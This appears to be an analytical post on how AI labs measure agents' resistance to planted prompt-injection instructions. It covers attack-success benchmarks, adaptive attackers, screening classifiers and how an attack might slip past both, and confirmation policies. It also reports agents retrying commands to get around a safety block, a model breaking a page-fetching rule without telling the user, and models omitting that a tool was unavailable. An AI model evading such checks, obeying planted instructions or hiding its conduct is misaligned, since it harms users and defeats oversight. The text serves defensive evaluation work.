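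The browser results have the same pattern. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 11 scenarios, but in those they succeeded in about 43% of attempts. A low average can therefore hide a few situations in which the agent is quite unreliable.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who sees a command fail can reword it, so the next attempt has a better chance than the last. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic describes an internal attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they face, and that repeated failures make them more likely to be caught.

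An attacker may not need to try repeatedly, because one instruction on a public page reaches every agent that visits. Suppose 10,000 agents running Opus 5 read the same page. If the page resembles the weak graphical-interface scenario, about 750 of them would obey the instruction. If it resembles one of the other 13 scenarios, probably hardly any would. Using the overall average of 0.54% would give an estimate of 54, which is wrong in both cases.

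### Tests with attacks chosen in advance

A fixed set of attacks makes comparisons easy, but it measures resistance only to attacks that people have already thought of. Anthropic warns that such sets can give a false sense of security, and it has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark on which its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason.

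The attacks in the current Gray Swan benchmark are also fixed before a new model is tested on them. Anthropic notes that the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable with the rest, because that model was a target in the competition that produced the attacks. Participants could adjust their wording until it worked on Gemini, whereas Opus 5 was tested on attacks written for other models.

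Claude Mythos 5 shows how misleading a single benchmark can be. At its release, Anthropic highlighted the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and a later test found that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time, close to the rate for Opus 5. Yet red-teamers' attacks in the browser succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and broke 71 of 129 scenarios. The benchmark's use of fixed attacks may not be the only reason for the gap, because the two tests also use different software. Mythos 5 did well in the graphical interface, where an automated attacker trained directly on the test scenarios succeeded only 0.82% of the time.

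Some tests with an adaptive attacker are less demanding than they sound. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models. It succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5, which may partly reflect how much Opus 5 differs from those models.

In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra withstood planted instructions 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. But the test uses attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also trains its models against. The result is good evidence that the training worked against that kind of attack, but weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods.

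*FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, is based on attacks the company found in real use. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, a recent Google model. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if it is right, a model can score perfectly on every earlier benchmark and still be vulnerable to the attacks in a new one.

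### Classifiers around the model

Many of Anthropic's products use classifiers to screen each tool result (whatever a web page, file or program returns to the agent) and flag content that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Anthropic calls these classifiers probes, but does not say alongside its test results whether they read the model's activations, as the probe with an AUC of 0.998 did, or only the content itself. A correct flag would show that the model held information about the attack only if the classifier read the model's activations, because one that reads only the content works separately from the model.

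Auto mode adds a second classifier that examines the agent's next action and blocks it if it looks dangerous. If an email contains a planted order to forward the inbox, the probe could flag the email when the agent opens it. If the probe missed it, the second classifier could still stop the agent from sending the messages.

Anthropic publishes success rates with and without the probes. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, again with extended thinking.

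| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, probes | Graphical interface, no probes | Graphical interface, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% |

The results for Opus 4.8 are the most informative because they include hundreds of successful attacks. Probes reduced the attack success rate by 70% in coding but by only 28% in the graphical interface. The difference may arise because instructions are harder to spot in a screenshot than in text, or because the graphical-interface attacker had trained directly on the test scenarios, while the coding attacker had trained on older models. Anthropic doesn't test these explanations separately.

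These reductions don't measure recall, because a probe might flag many attacks that the model would have ignored anyway, which would raise its recall without changing the success rate. Anthropic reports neither recall nor a false positive rate with these results, so they don't show what share of attacks the probes catch or how often they interrupt legitimate work.

The chance of a false alarm grows over a long task, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If a probe wrongly flags one tool result in 1,000 and the agent reads 50 results per task, the formula for independent attempts gives a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm per task. The actual figure would depend on the websites. An agent that keeps visiting pages with bold cookie notices might trigger the alarm constantly, since Li and colleagues' probe scored such notices nearly the same as attacks.

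Together, the two classifiers in auto mode were far more effective than the probes alone in the other tests. In the browser, they reduced the number of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from about 406 of 1,290 attempts to 1. Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past each classifier independently. If each missed 5% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 0.25% would get past both. But an attacker who makes a harmful request look like part of the user's task could get past both at once, so the combined miss rate could be higher than that.

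Auto mode also makes the models look more alike than they are. Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 differed greatly in how well they resisted the attacks on their own, and with auto mode all three had attack success rates near zero. This is good for customers, but it means we can learn almost nothing about what the model noticed from the complete product's rate.

### What users see

When a classifier stops an attack, the user may learn that someone tampered with a page, or may only see that the task failed. Anthropic does not say what its users see when it reports these results. If a business receives an invoice with a planted payment instruction and nobody tells the staff about the attack, they may open the invoice again or keep dealing with whoever sent it.

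OpenAI's agents have a confirmation policy, instructions about when to stop and ask for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, though not specifically against planted instructions. It reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

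When an agent asks a user to approve an action, the request may not show what prompted it. If a planted notice has replaced a supplier's bank details, the user sees an ordinary payment to a plausible account and may well approve it. A warning that the new details came from a line of faint print would be much more useful, but the agent can give one only if it has noticed something odd about that line.

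Warnings sometimes go to the agent first. In Codex, a second model called Auto-review can block a command and send the agent an instruction to avoid similar actions. OpenAI ran tests that began just after such a block. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Even when a classifier correctly identifies a dangerous action, its effectiveness therefore depends partly on how the agent responds.

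### Resisting an instruction without recognising it

A low attack success rate is good evidence that an agent seldom obeys planted instructions, but weak evidence that it recognises them as tampering. Training can teach a model to keep to the user's request whatever else is on the page. Such a model would ignore both a malicious command and an invitation to join a mailing list because neither is part of the request, without judging either to be hostile.

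OpenAI trains its models to identify injection attempts as well as resist them. It also tested agents on a browsing task in which a simulated message board contained improper instructions, such as an instruction to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them, so its good result doesn't come only from avoiding the board. But OpenAI doesn't report how often Astra told the user about the instructions.

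Extended thinking doesn't consistently help, which suggests that recognition doesn't depend on careful reasoning about the page. In Anthropic's coding test, thinking reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser it raised the rate from 17.8% to 31.5%. Reasoning can help a model recognize an injected instruction, but it may also give the model more opportunity to find reasons to follow one.

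An agent's activations might show whether it recognises an attack that it never mentions. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder translates activations into words. When Opus 5 broke an explicit rule about how to fetch web pages and did not tell the user, the tool's output included "deceptive" and "dishonest". Such translations are suggestive at best, and this example concerns the model's own misconduct, not an attack. Anthropic reports no similar readings from the injection tests, where they could help distinguish agents that recognise an attack from agents that only carry on with their task.

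A more direct test would record whether the agent mentions the planted instruction in its final message, and how often it gives the same warning about a harmless notice on an otherwise identical page. OpenAI already measures whether models disclose a simpler problem, in which a task requires web search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave out that the tool was unavailable.
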